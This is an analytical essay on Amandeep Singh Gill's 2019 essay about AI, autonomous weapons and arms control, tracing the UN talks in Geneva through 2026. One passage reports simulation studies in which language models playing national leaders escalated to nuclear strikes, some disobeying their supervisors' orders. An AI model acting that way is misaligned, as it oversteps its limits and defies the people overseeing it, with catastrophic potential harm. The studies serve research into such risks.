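# Amandeep Singh Gill's "Artificial Intelligence and International Security: The Long View" (2019)

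## The author, the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and the essay

*Artificial Intelligence and International Security: The Long View* is a short essay by the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill on how artificial intelligence will affect war, the balance of power and arms control. Cambridge University Press published it online on 7 June 2019 in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, as part of a roundtable on AI and the future of global affairs. In the abstract, Gill looks about two decades ahead. He had just represented India and was by then working for the United Nations, but the views are his own, according to a note on the first page.

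Gill expects AI to change how armies fight and which states hold power, and thinks the habits of traditional arms control suit it badly. He argues that states will eventually need binding rules, but can make a good start with shared principles and technical standards. In his view, they can also divide the rule-making into tiers, with intergovernmental bodies, national governments and industry each handling part of it.

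In 2017 and 2018, just before the essay, Gill chaired the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), while campaigners call them killer robots. States have not agreed on a legal definition.

Gill trained as an electronics engineer in Chandigarh and joined India's diplomatic service in 1992. He later earned a doctorate at King's College London on "nuclear learning" in multilateral forums, roughly how states revise their ideas about nuclear weapons by dealing with one another. He was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018, according to the introduction to the Carnegie Council's podcast interview *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023).

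### The treaty and its rules

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states negotiated in 1979 and 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The restrictions are in protocols, separate agreements attached to the main treaty, and states can add protocols for new weapons. The five so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Campaigners often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states used it to ban a weapon pre-emptively.

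In an article in the magazine *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018), Gill explains why autonomous weapons are discussed in this forum. The treaty is flexible and balances humanitarian principles against military necessity, so states with very different views could begin to talk. Every country with established or emerging AI capabilities also belongs to it. He lists eleven: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, Israel, China, India, Japan and South Korea.

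The drawback of including everyone was that the group discussing autonomous weapons could adopt a report only by consensus. The treaty had 125 parties at the time, and a single determined state could hold up a sentence or a whole decision. The rule even affected the group's schedule. In August 2018 the group recommended ten days of meetings for the following year. That November, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, Russia alone got this cut to seven.

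Much of the discussion was about international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross summarised its core duties in a collection that the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), published for the first meeting. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and military targets from civilian objects. The attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must call off an attack that turns out to break either rule. These duties fall on people, and Davison argues that nobody can hand them to a machine. If a commander launches a weapon that hunts for targets over a wide area, for a long time, with no supervision, the commander does not know where or when the attack will happen, and it becomes doubtful whether anyone has made the judgements the law requires.

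Everyone at the talks accepted that this law applies. They disagreed about whether to add to it, and in what form. A state that joins a treaty or protocol takes on binding rules, obligations under international law. Non-binding norms, also called soft law, include principles, declarations, codes of conduct and technical standards. A state that ignores them may pay a political price but breaks no law. (Diplomats sometimes describe a declaration as "politically binding", which means that it is not legally binding.)

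### The first meeting, November 2017

Governments had discussed autonomous weapons informally in Geneva since 2014. In December 2016 they turned the talks into a formal Group of Governmental Experts and made Gill its chair. Any interested state may attend, as may UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups, so the group is broader than the small panel of specialists its name suggests.

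The UN expert group on autonomous weapons was supposed to meet in April 2017 but did not meet until November. Mary Wareham (2017), in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, attributes the delay to unpaid dues, most of them owed by Brazil, which had paid nothing since 2010.

Gill proposed modest aims for the group in an introduction to the UNODA collection. It would find out what the technology and its military uses really were and agree on definitions, leaving policy options for the next stage. Every earlier technology, from gunpowder to rocketry, had caused trouble for arms control, but he thought this one might be new in that people could lose control over the waging of war itself.

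Gill circulated a three-page "food-for-thought" paper for the meeting of 13 to 17 November, with broad questions about technology, military effects, law and ethics, and brought in four panels of outside experts. Eighty-six countries took part. According to Wareham, Gill tried to keep the technology panel on wider issues, but the delegates kept returning to the weapons.

The states agreed on two points of substance: the CCW was the right framework, and humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. They also agreed to discuss in 2018 how to characterise the weapons, how humans and machines should interact, and what the policy options were. Most of them complained that the draft report lacked ambition. Gill replied that he shared the disappointment from a national perspective, but that the text could sharpen the next year's work. The states adopted it at about seven on the Friday evening.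 Gill was less patient with the alarm outside the talks, and told the press, "The robots are not taking over the world." The remark also appears in The Verge's interview with him from the following August, *Inside the United Nations' effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018).

At this meeting, Gill found a way to work within the consensus rule by splitting the record in two. The conclusions, which every state had to accept, stayed short. Everything else, including opposing views, went into a "chair's summary", for which the chair alone took responsibility. In the *UN Chronicle*, Gill calls it a practical device for capturing disagreement without blocking progress.

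In the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the agreed findings fill about four pages and the chair's summary about twelve, which suggests how much Gill relied on the summary. The drawback was that the agreed findings said less about human control. In the summary Gill could write that delegations generally viewed human control as a core concept. The agreed pages refer to a "chain of human command and control", but they mention human control over the weapon's critical functions, or over the use of force as such, only when describing what some states had proposed.

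### The two sessions of 2018

The group met again on 9–13 April and 27–31 August 2018. Part of the difficulty with human control was vocabulary. In UNODA's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers the April session, Gill set out the rival terms in columns. The verbs were maintain, ensure, exert and preserve. The qualifiers were substantive, meaningful, appropriate, sufficient and two kinds of minimum. The nouns were participation, involvement, responsibility, supervision, validation, control, judgement and decision, each preceded by "human". These terms can be combined into 192 phrases, and states had reasons for preferring some to others.

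Gill's way around this was a diagram that people came to call the "sunrise slide". Instead of asking for the one right phrase, he laid out the life of a weapon as a series of stages and asked what humans could do at each. The April version had four. By the end of August the group had added one at either end, and the list ran as follows:

0. political direction before development begins
1. research and development
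2. tests and formal certification of the weapon
3. deployment, including the training of operators and the chain of command
4. use, with the option of calling off an attack
5. assessment after use

The slide spreads human control over six stages instead of relying entirely on a "human in the loop" at the moment of firing. Engineers exercise some control when they decide whether an operator will be able to interrupt the weapon, and so do the lawyers who review it before an army adopts it. Spreading responsibility over six stages could leave nobody responsible. Some delegations answered this concern by arguing that each stage carries its own accountability, and the group agreed that accountability "threads together" the stages. This resolves the concern only in principle, because the group did not work out how much control any stage needs and listed the question for further discussion.

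A line on the slide also shows Gill's view that national rules could cover every stage, while international or industry rules might cover only some. He made the same point to The Verge shortly before the August session, saying that if governments worked only at the level of international treaties and ignored what national authorities and industry were doing, the chances of success would be "not that great". The 2019 essay presents this idea in a more general form as tiered governance.

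### Ten principles and four options

The August session ended with ten "possible guiding principles". They fall into four groups by subject:

- Law and responsibility. Humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions on using them, over the weapon's whole life cycle, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command, and must check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
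- Safety and security. Developers should consider hacking, proliferation and theft by terrorists, and should assess and reduce risks from design through to deployment.
- Benefits. States should consider whether the technology could help armies comply with the law, and should not hamper peaceful uses of it.
- How to conduct the discussion. Policymakers should not anthropomorphise these systems, that is, treat them as if they were human agents. The CCW is an appropriate framework.

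"Must" appears only in the group of principles on law and responsibility, where states were largely restating what they already accepted. Most of the others use "should". None of the ten principles prohibits a weapon or requires a human to approve a particular attack. Anja Kaspersen, who headed the UN disarmament office's Geneva branch at the time, pointed out in the Carnegie Council interview that the principles refer to a "responsible" chain of command and not to "meaningful" human control, the phrase that campaigners wanted. She considers this a strength of the principles because she doubts that a person can easily control such a system once an army has built it into a weapon.

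Gill presents the ten principles as a model of guidance short of binding law, and they are the essay's main military example of soft law in practice. He does not mention that he had chaired the group that produced them, though the omission is not serious.

The principles left open what measures states should take, as the group recorded in the United Nations report, which sorted the proposals into four categories. The first was to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed wording for a negotiating mandate, with the aim of ensuring meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions. The second was to issue a political declaration, which France and Germany had proposed in 2017 along with a code of conduct. The third was to do more work on the human-machine interface and on applying existing law, for instance by sharing good practice in weapons reviews.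 The fourth was to take no further legal measures, on the ground that existing law was enough. The group added that the options were not necessarily mutually exclusive, and some delegations saw a declaration as a step towards a treaty. When The Verge asked Gill which option he preferred, he said that as chair he had no view.

Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 26 states in favour of a ban on fully autonomous weapons at the end of the April session. China was one of them, but it wanted to ban only their use, not their development or production. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it yet. These figures come from a campaign that wanted a treaty, but it named every state on its lists.

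Of the eleven countries that Gill lists as having AI capabilities, only China called for a ban, and then only on use. Seven (France, Germany, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) were among the dozen or so that Wareham recorded as opposed to negotiating new law. A ban would have had broad support, but very few of the states most likely to build the weapons would have backed it. Under the consensus rule, it could not even reach negotiation. Gill does not mention this division in the essay, writing only that agreement on norms for military AI "could take time".

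### What Gill took from the chair

The *UN Chronicle* article came out on 21 December 2018, less than six months before the essay. In it, Gill calls the August outcome a plus for multilateralism at a difficult moment. He is franker there about what had made the work hard, and three of the difficulties also appear in the essay.

Arms control specialists tend to think of weapons as discrete physical objects, such as missiles or mines, but autonomy is a capability that many different weapons can have.

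Another was industry, which holds much of the expertise and feared the stigma of association with killer robots. The fear had some basis, since in the weeks before the April session the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had written to Google about its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to sift drone video. AI researchers had also called for a boycott of a South Korean university over a research centre it had opened with an arms manufacturer. Not all companies stayed away, however, and a speaker from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had told the November 2017 meeting that the company supported a ban.

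The remaining difficulty was the search for a definition. Many delegates had hoped for what Gill calls a technical bright line, a measurable property that would separate the worrying new weapons from those already covered by existing rules. He thought the 2018 discussions had moved people away from that idea, and one case before the group, an anti-tank artillery round, may help explain why. A human chooses the target area and fires. The round then releases two submunitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call it back. On a plain reading of "selects and attacks targets without further human action", this is an autonomous weapon, yet it had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The official who presented it argued that its precision made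 it less destructive than an ordinary explosive shell.

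## How AI changes war and why the essay finds arms control a poor fit

Military planners want to act quickly and accurately, and to adjust their use of force to a war's political aim. Gill writes that AI could offer all of this at the risk of only "mangled metal and fried computers". He expects this prospect to appeal most to rich countries with shrinking populations and little tolerance for casualties.

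Gill acknowledges that remote and automatic weapons are decades old, citing examples such as the Tomahawk cruise missile and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. He sees a shift from rule-based systems to data-driven ones. In a rule-based system, an engineer writes the conditions for firing, such as a certain speed and direction of approach, and anyone who reads them can work out what the weapon will do. A machine-learning system instead adjusts itself until its answers fit a large set of examples. It can handle far more data, but it may pick up patterns that its programmers never noticed, and they cannot be sure how it will react to something unlike the examples.

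Gill's main example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses software to sift drone video. It helps people find targets by processing footage much faster than they could. Armies can also do this computing close to the front, so they don't have to send all the data home over vulnerable links. Maven, as Gill describes it, does not attack anything, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), excludes such decision aids from its definition of autonomous weapons. The definition does include Phalanx-type guns and even landmines, neither of which needs AI. Autonomy in weapons is much older than machine learning, so Gill's case for a break with the past depends on autonomy spreading to tasks where people used to make the choice.

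Gill thinks wars between robot armies are unlikely within two decades, but he is certain that weapons will have much more autonomy and that soldiers will work more closely with machines. Drone swarms and the tracking of nuclear submarines in the deep ocean also become feasible. He writes that the prospect of losing human control could "eventually" set AI weapons apart. He had raised the same worry in the UNODA collection, where he suggested that the weapon could "fuse with the wielder".

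### Eleven countries and the loss of trust

Gill knows of no sector outside the cyber domain where commercial stakes are so high and so mixed up with security. Of the eleven countries he cites as having relevant capabilities, all except Israel belong to the G20 group of large economies, and most are in the Asia-Pacific, where one state's defences often look like a threat to its neighbour. The overlap between commerce and security matters for arms control because a government that holds back on AI for the sake of security may also give up economic growth.

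China and the United States are the strongest competitors in AI. If data, computing power, state investment and entrepreneurial talent determine who leads, the two will pull further ahead of other countries, but Gill says this is "not written in stone". Techniques that need less data could help Europe, Canada and Japan. India has a billion digital identities and half a billion smartphone users, which might give it an advantage in applying AI to development. States that fall behind might turn to cyberattacks or traditional weapons of mass destruction.

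Gill writes that the first effect of the AI contest has been a loss of mutual trust. American analysts read China's 2017 AI plan as a bid to leap ahead in military technology, and the public debate reminded him of the Western panic after Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. He also quotes Vladimir Putin telling students in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, and cites Donald Trump's executive order of February 2019 on keeping America's lead. These examples are good evidence that leaders were talking about a race, but weaker evidence that AI caused the distrust, since these governments had many other disputes.

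By 2026 the forecast of more autonomy looks sound, while the loss of human control is still mostly a warning. The ICRC reports that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and that a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. It also sees armies relaxing the limits on targets and locations. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president said that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026). Both were campaigning for a treaty, yet they did not claim that this was already happening.

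Business and defence are still entangled too. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at a US government laboratory, describe partnerships between arms contractors and leading AI companies to build military tools. They also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who in 2023 called China the only other AI superpower, so the two-country lead seems to have lasted at least until 2023. The signs on trust are poor but indirect. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, though that is weak evidence about AI or China.

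### Three questions with two answers each

Gill poses three questions for arms control: whether AI in weapons would make governments more willing to use force, whether it would make relations between rival powers less stable, and whether it would start new arms races and strengthen "shadowy nonstate actors". The second question is about strategic stability, which exists when rivals have little incentive to strike first or race for new arms.

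Gill gives no simple answer to these questions. One of his examples is the hypersonic glide vehicle, which a rocket carries up and releases to glide and manoeuvre towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound. AI might help China's version, the DF-ZF, get past an opponent's missile defences. If China feared that those defences would stop it from retaliating after an attack, the vehicle would restore deterrence. The opponent, however, might see a weapon for a surprise attack and prepare its own forces to fire sooner. Similarly, the same drone swarm could protect a group of warships or break through a coastal defence.

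Gill's other two pairs concern wars already under way. Moving computing to the front line could make distant forces harder to surprise, but it could also make a war harder to end. Autonomous weapons might quickly subdue a rebel force, or give the rebels an excuse to attack civilians and digital infrastructure. Gill says little else about non-state actors and never works out whether AI would strengthen them, although that question seems at least as pressing as the others.

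The examples show that whether a weapon is stabilising depends on who has it and what the other side fears, but they do not help a government decide what to do. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had offered a more usable test in the UNODA collection. He asked whether autonomous weapons would give national leaders more or less control over starting, escalating and ending a war. More than thirty countries already used automatic defences against rockets and missiles, and he thought these probably helped, because they reduce the gain from striking first. If both sides used autonomous weapons to attack, fighting could become too fast for leaders to follow. Submarine drones out of radio contact might also keep fighting after a ceasefire.

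Scharre's other worry was that machines cannot tell when an order no longer makes sense. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a satellite warning of an American missile attack because it did not fit the wider situation, and he was right. Later experiments give this worry some support. In one that Fujimoto and Benz describe, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. These were games with general-purpose chatbots, so they are better evidence about the danger of giving such models command decisions than about any weapon in service.

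A year or so after the 2019 essay, Gill was more definite about arms races in *A New Arms Race and Global Stability*. He pointed out that Cold War rivals could watch each other's nuclear tests and missile launches, but progress in AI has no such outward signs. Each side has to guess, and probably overestimates the other's capability and hostility. He was also more worried about submarines. Nuclear powers keep missiles at sea so that some will survive a first strike, and AI could help an enemy follow the submarines from port. It is hard to see how this could also make war less likely, because a state that expects to lose its submarines has a reason to fire early.

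### What an inspector can count

Gill writes that arms control specialists know tanks, aircraft and missiles, "not data and algorithms", and mostly want binding law with intrusive inspections. He gives four reasons why AI does not suit this approach.

The first, familiar from the Geneva talks, is that inspectors cannot count autonomy as they would count objects. Suppose a state has a hundred armed drones whose software picks out armoured vehicles in the camera image and waits for an operator to approve an attack. If the state installs an update overnight that removes the need for approval, it has a hundred autonomous weapons by morning. An inspector who counted, weighed or X-rayed the drones before and after the update would find no difference.

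Cold War inspectors solved a problem that looks similar. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Fujimoto and Benz use this case to show that AI lacks a comparable test, since no physical measurement reveals what a program will do.

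This is a strong objection to any treaty that would limit each side to a fixed number of autonomous weapons, such as five hundred. Negotiators could try to count every armed drone that might become autonomous, but then the limit would cover many weapons that states want to keep and that nobody had objected to. The objection does not apply to a treaty that regulates how armies use the weapons, because such a treaty needs no total. Existing law also covers software updates, even though they are invisible. According to the ICRC, states must carry out a new legal review when they modify a weapon in a way that alters its function. The overnight update would clearly qualify, but the difficulty is that the state conducts the review itself.

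Gill's second reason is that the technology seems to shift "about every six months", which is too fast for "rigid normative frameworks". States ran into a similar problem after they banned projectiles filled with poison gas in 1899. In the First World War, Germany released gas from canisters at Ypres and argued that the ban did not apply. Scharre concludes that bans made in advance work best when they are simple and aim at a weapon's purpose instead of its technical features. On this view, states can still have a treaty on a fast-changing technology, but they should keep technical specifications out of it.

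Slow negotiation is a separate objection, and it applies to every kind of treaty. A weapon is easier to give up before armies depend on it, but if talks take a decade, it may be in service before there is a rule.

### Looking inside the software

The third reason is that it is hard to verify whether a state is keeping its commitments on AI. An inspector looking for a nuclear or chemical weapons programme can follow the production process through its plants and materials, but Gill writes that training data and algorithms pose "unique challenges". He adds in a footnote that AI could make traditional verification much cheaper. He gives no example, but a program that can search drone video could presumably search satellite pictures for missile sites, which would help verify missile treaties but do little for treaties on AI.

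To check the drones in the example, inspectors would have to read the targeting software and then confirm that the drones were running it. Cryptography can help with the confirmation in principle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a method for proving what a model has computed. The method took 803 seconds on one high-end chip to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. A drone's software would be smaller, but a state could still install a different program after the inspectors left.

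States would also have to let the inspectors in. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who check that an army lacks one weapon may learn which others it has. The paper therefore argues that arms control for AI in general is likely to fail, but that a narrow limit on developing superintelligence has a better chance, since states could keep the relevant computing centres apart from their military ones. Autonomous weapons allow no such separation, because inspectors would need to see the software that an enemy would most like to study.

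Other researchers are more optimistic about inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the inspection of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, with political will and privacy as the main obstacles. But those inspectors would be looking for particularly powerful new weapons, such as weapons of mass destruction, and a factory visit would not reveal what an overnight update had changed.

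Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI, which at least depends on physical chips and electricity. Their proposal relies on the hypothesis that more computing power means more danger in military systems specifically, which they say still needs testing. This may be true of large models that advise commanders, but it seems less likely to hold for drones, because a program that recognises vehicles can be small enough to run on the drone itself. They also compare AI with biology, where decades of negotiation have failed to add formal verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Biological research is spread around the world, much of it is private, and most of it has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

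Gill's fourth reason also concerns private ownership. Companies have the intellectual property and the best people, and they do not take part in the forums where states negotiate. He qualifies this in another footnote, noting that Google employees' protests over Project Maven had given the industry something like an early vote. He does not mention that DeepMind had sent a speaker to his own first meeting. States can still make a treaty without the companies, because treaties bind states, which can in turn bind the companies in their territory and set terms when they buy weapons. The companies' absence does leave negotiators less well informed and make inspections more complicated.

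### A treaty without inspectors

That leaves verification as the serious problem, and the CCW, the treaty under which Gill chaired his talks, offers a test of how serious it is. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, like the rest of the treaty, has no verification provisions. The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on power or wavelength. It has held as binding law on a changing technology without inspections or weapons counts.

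The comparison is less encouraging when it comes to motives. Scharre thinks bans depend largely on how horrible a weapon seems compared with how useful it is, and he notes that blinding lasers had little military use. Gill, however, says the pressures to bring AI into security are "too powerful to be rolled back". Scharre also thinks states can do without formal inspections only if they have another way to see what their rivals are doing. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret programme, reportedly in part because it assumed the Americans had one too. The laser protocol shows that states can make binding law without inspections, but not that they would obey such a law when the weapon is valuable and cheating is easy.

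The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives an example of rules that avoid the counting problem. It supports a draft text that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The draft also requires human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and to restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The second rule would exclude as a target a civilian bus that had carried soldiers in the morning and returned to its normal route by the afternoon.

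All of this applies to the hundred drones, whatever software they run. They could attack tanks if the other conditions were met, but they could not hunt for people. Compliance would remain hard to prove. Wreckage can show what a drone hit, but not whether an operator approved the attack, so a state accused of letting a machine choose the target could always answer that a person chose it. But the state would then be admitting that somebody chose to hit the bus and can be held responsible under the existing law of war.

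In Scharre's survey, simple prohibitions have the best record, while complicated rules about when an army may use a weapon have often failed in wartime, as the 1907 rules on bombing cities did. The CCW's limits on landmines also disappointed, and in 1997 most states replaced them with a complete ban on mines that people set off. This record suggests that the ICRC's ban on targeting people has better prospects than its more detailed restrictions on everything else. But armies may find weapons that can target soldiers very useful, which makes even the simple ban difficult to agree on.

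The difficulty of verification therefore weakens every kind of treaty, but some more than others. A limit on numbers would be nearly meaningless if nobody could check it. A rule on targets or human control would still guide engineers on what to build and commanders on what to refuse, and give other states a standard for judging an attack. It would be weakest against a government determined to cheat.

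Gill seems to have moved partly towards this view. In 2019 he advised against adding AI to existing arms control talks because the old analogies would mislead people. His first recommendation in *A New Arms Race and Global Stability* is to bring autonomous weapons into those talks. He also asks the Geneva group to agree on national reviews of autonomous weapons and to exclude any that cannot comply with humanitarian law. He does not explain why his position on existing talks changed, but a commitment to exclude unlawful weapons would not require counting them.

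## Principles first, binding rules later

Gill begins the programme in the last part of the essay by conceding that states are in this "for the long haul", because the economic, political and security reasons for using AI are too strong to reverse. He adds that defence ministries will have good arguments for it. AI might reduce civilian deaths by distinguishing targets more reliably, keep soldiers out of danger, help against terrorists and save money. Officials can cite these benefits to counter fears of runaway robots or accidental war. Gill does not propose a complete ban.

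He then asks people in different fields to learn from one another, so that diplomats, generals and lawyers understand AI and programmers think about its effect on security. Rules will work only if the people writing them know what the technology can and cannot do. Gill also wants international bodies, governments and industry to share the work in tiers, but he does not say which tier should do what.

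### Informal talks and the nuclear lock

In 2019 governments admitted to investing in military AI, but according to Gill none admitted to having an autonomous weapon. This makes it hard to build trust, because officials cannot reassure each other about weapons they do not acknowledge. Governments could add the subject to their existing talks on cybersecurity and arms control, or start new talks about civilian AI that armies might adapt. Gill prefers new talks, partly because companies would be more willing to attend if they could discuss technology such as image recognition without fear of being called makers of killer robots.

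His other reason is the risk of false analogies, and a footnote gives two from his own experience. One is the question of whether existing international law applies to cyber conflict, which he calls a bane of discussions on cyber norms. Raising it for autonomous weapons would have been a step backwards, since the states in Geneva had already settled it. The other is the habit of reasoning about cyberspace in terms of nuclear deterrence.

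The new talks would be informal. In track 1.5 dialogue officials meet outsiders such as academics and engineers, and in track 2 dialogue only outsiders take part. Gill gives the talks three aims:

- to understand how each country develops, tests, deploys and uses AI
- to share good practices and cautionary experiences
- to get the participants working on common problems instead of treating every gain as a rival's loss, with data and findings that they pool or leave with a trusted third party

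Gill cites as a precedent the political scientist Joseph Nye's story about permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. During the Cold War, someone leaked the idea to the Soviets in an informal dialogue so that they could make their weapons safer too.

The precedent applies well to safety measures that do not affect a weapon's performance in combat. The United States lost nothing if a rogue Soviet officer could no longer use a warhead. Many lessons about AI are riskier to share. Engineers who explain how their drone mistook a bus for a tank may also show a rival how to disguise a tank as a bus. Nye's story therefore supports sharing safeguards and testing procedures more strongly than it supports pooling data.

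### Guidance without a treaty

Gill accepts that agreeing on norms for military AI could take time, but he thinks that influencing its use by other means, such as a set of principles, "brooks no delay". Governments distrust each other and tend to see multilateral negotiations as a chance for "lawfare", the use of law as a weapon against a rival, so he would have them start from shared values. Principles can also influence engineers before any regulator has clear authority.

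Gill's military example is the ten guiding principles from Geneva. His civilian example is a draft by a European Union expert group, which wanted AI to do good, avoid harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair and be explicable. The EU later passed a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, but it exempts military uses.

Engineering standards are the other means. At a minimum, Gill wants a common vocabulary for assessing risks and for making designs safe and reliable. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, had begun one with a glossary for discussing the ethics of autonomous systems. He hopes further standards will gradually bring global practice into line with responsible principles.

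A glossary could help engineers in different countries compare their tests. It would probably have helped the diplomats less, since they understood both "control" and "judgement" but disagreed about which to accept. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) reports that in August 2024 they were still arguing over definitions and the necessary degree of human oversight.

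Gill proposes principles and standards as a first step towards a treaty, not a replacement for one. He calls them "a good start" and writes that binding norms "will eventually be necessary". He expects a "patient buildup of shared norms", with adjustments as states learn from "less-than-catastrophic failures". He does not say how to tell when it is time for binding rules. This is a serious gap, because a government that never wants a treaty can agree that one will "eventually" be necessary and still delay it indefinitely.

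### Whether principles can stand in for law

Critics of the Geneva principles had raised this problem before the essay came out. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, told the expert group in March 2019 that the principles were "an inadequate response". In Bonnie Docherty's *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the organisation even objected to the group spending an afternoon on the principles instead of on the competing proposals for what to do next. Docherty said that some of the principles merely restated the law and others restated points that nobody disputed. They acknowledged risks but included no measures to deal with them, and nothing in them suggested a treaty as a possible goal, although most states in the room had called for one. Docherty argued that if the CCW was an appropriate framework, as the last principle stated,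 then states should use it as its founders intended and write a new protocol.

That November, the British non-profit Article 36 went through the text line by line in its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). In it, Richard Moyes points out that no state had ever denied that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, so affirming it defeated a "straw man". The principles also leave out human rights law, which matters when police use a weapon outside a war.

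Moyes's most interesting objection is about accountability. The principles place it with a human chain of command, and he agrees that machines cannot be held accountable. But a commander who launches the kind of wide-ranging, unsupervised weapon that Davison described is accountable for what it hits, even if the commander could not reasonably have foreseen the result. The principles do not address this gap, and Moyes fears that armies will get used to it until nobody is really responsible.

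Moyes also found evidence that the principles could take the place of something stronger. Two years after proposing a political declaration, France and Germany presented the unchanged guiding principles as that declaration under the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic coalition. This allowed them to argue that they had kept their word.

This criticism of France and Germany is fair, but it is limited evidence about law, because the declaration would not have been legally binding either. The coalition also asked states to elaborate and expand the principles, so it did not treat them as finished. The relabelling did mean missing a chance to agree on something more.

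Gill's defenders reply that the consensus rule allowed nothing stronger. Without the principles, the group would have had a thinner report and still no treaty. The 2018 report kept a binding instrument on its list of options, and the principles were "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". This is a convincing defence of what Gill did as chair, but it doesn't settle whether principles then lead to law, and there are now seven years of evidence on that question.

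### Seven years of talks

The sequence started well when CCW states adopted an eleventh principle in November 2019, on human-machine interaction, which the first ten had largely left out. Under this principle, the interaction should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with international law, and its quality and extent should depend on factors such as the weapon's capabilities and the setting in which it is used. Moyes thought the principle useful, but only as a "placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

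That work came slowly. The group finished 2021 without a substantive agreement, and the treaty's Review Conference that December did little more than let it continue. In 2023 states gave the group until 2026 to "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument". In diplomacy, an instrument can be a treaty or a declaration, and elements are only the material for one, so governments had not yet agreed to write either.

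According to Klare and Liang, many delegations at the August 2024 session supported legally binding restrictions, while India, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed wording they found too restrictive. Some frustrated delegations began to talk about going to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Brazil warned that consensus "should not be an excuse" for delay.

The group completed its task in September 2026, when its 128 member countries agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

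On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group that wants a treaty, but his accounts of the talks are unusually detailed.

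The 163 votes for the resolution can't be counted as 163 votes for a treaty, because the resolution left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a closer measure, the campaign's own count from halfway through the Review Conference in November. In April 2018 the campaign had counted 26 states in favour of a ban. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the growth in support, because a binding instrument need not be a ban and Docherty was already speaking of a majority for a binding instrument in 2019.

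Opposition has narrowed a little. France and the United Kingdom rejected negotiations in 2018 but were not among the five countries that later voted no. The United States, Russia and Israel have not changed their positions.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, had submitted a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions, and voluntary guidelines instead of a protocol.

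These two governments wanted non-binding norms in place of law, not as a step towards it, so their preference is better evidence for the critics than the French and German relabelling.

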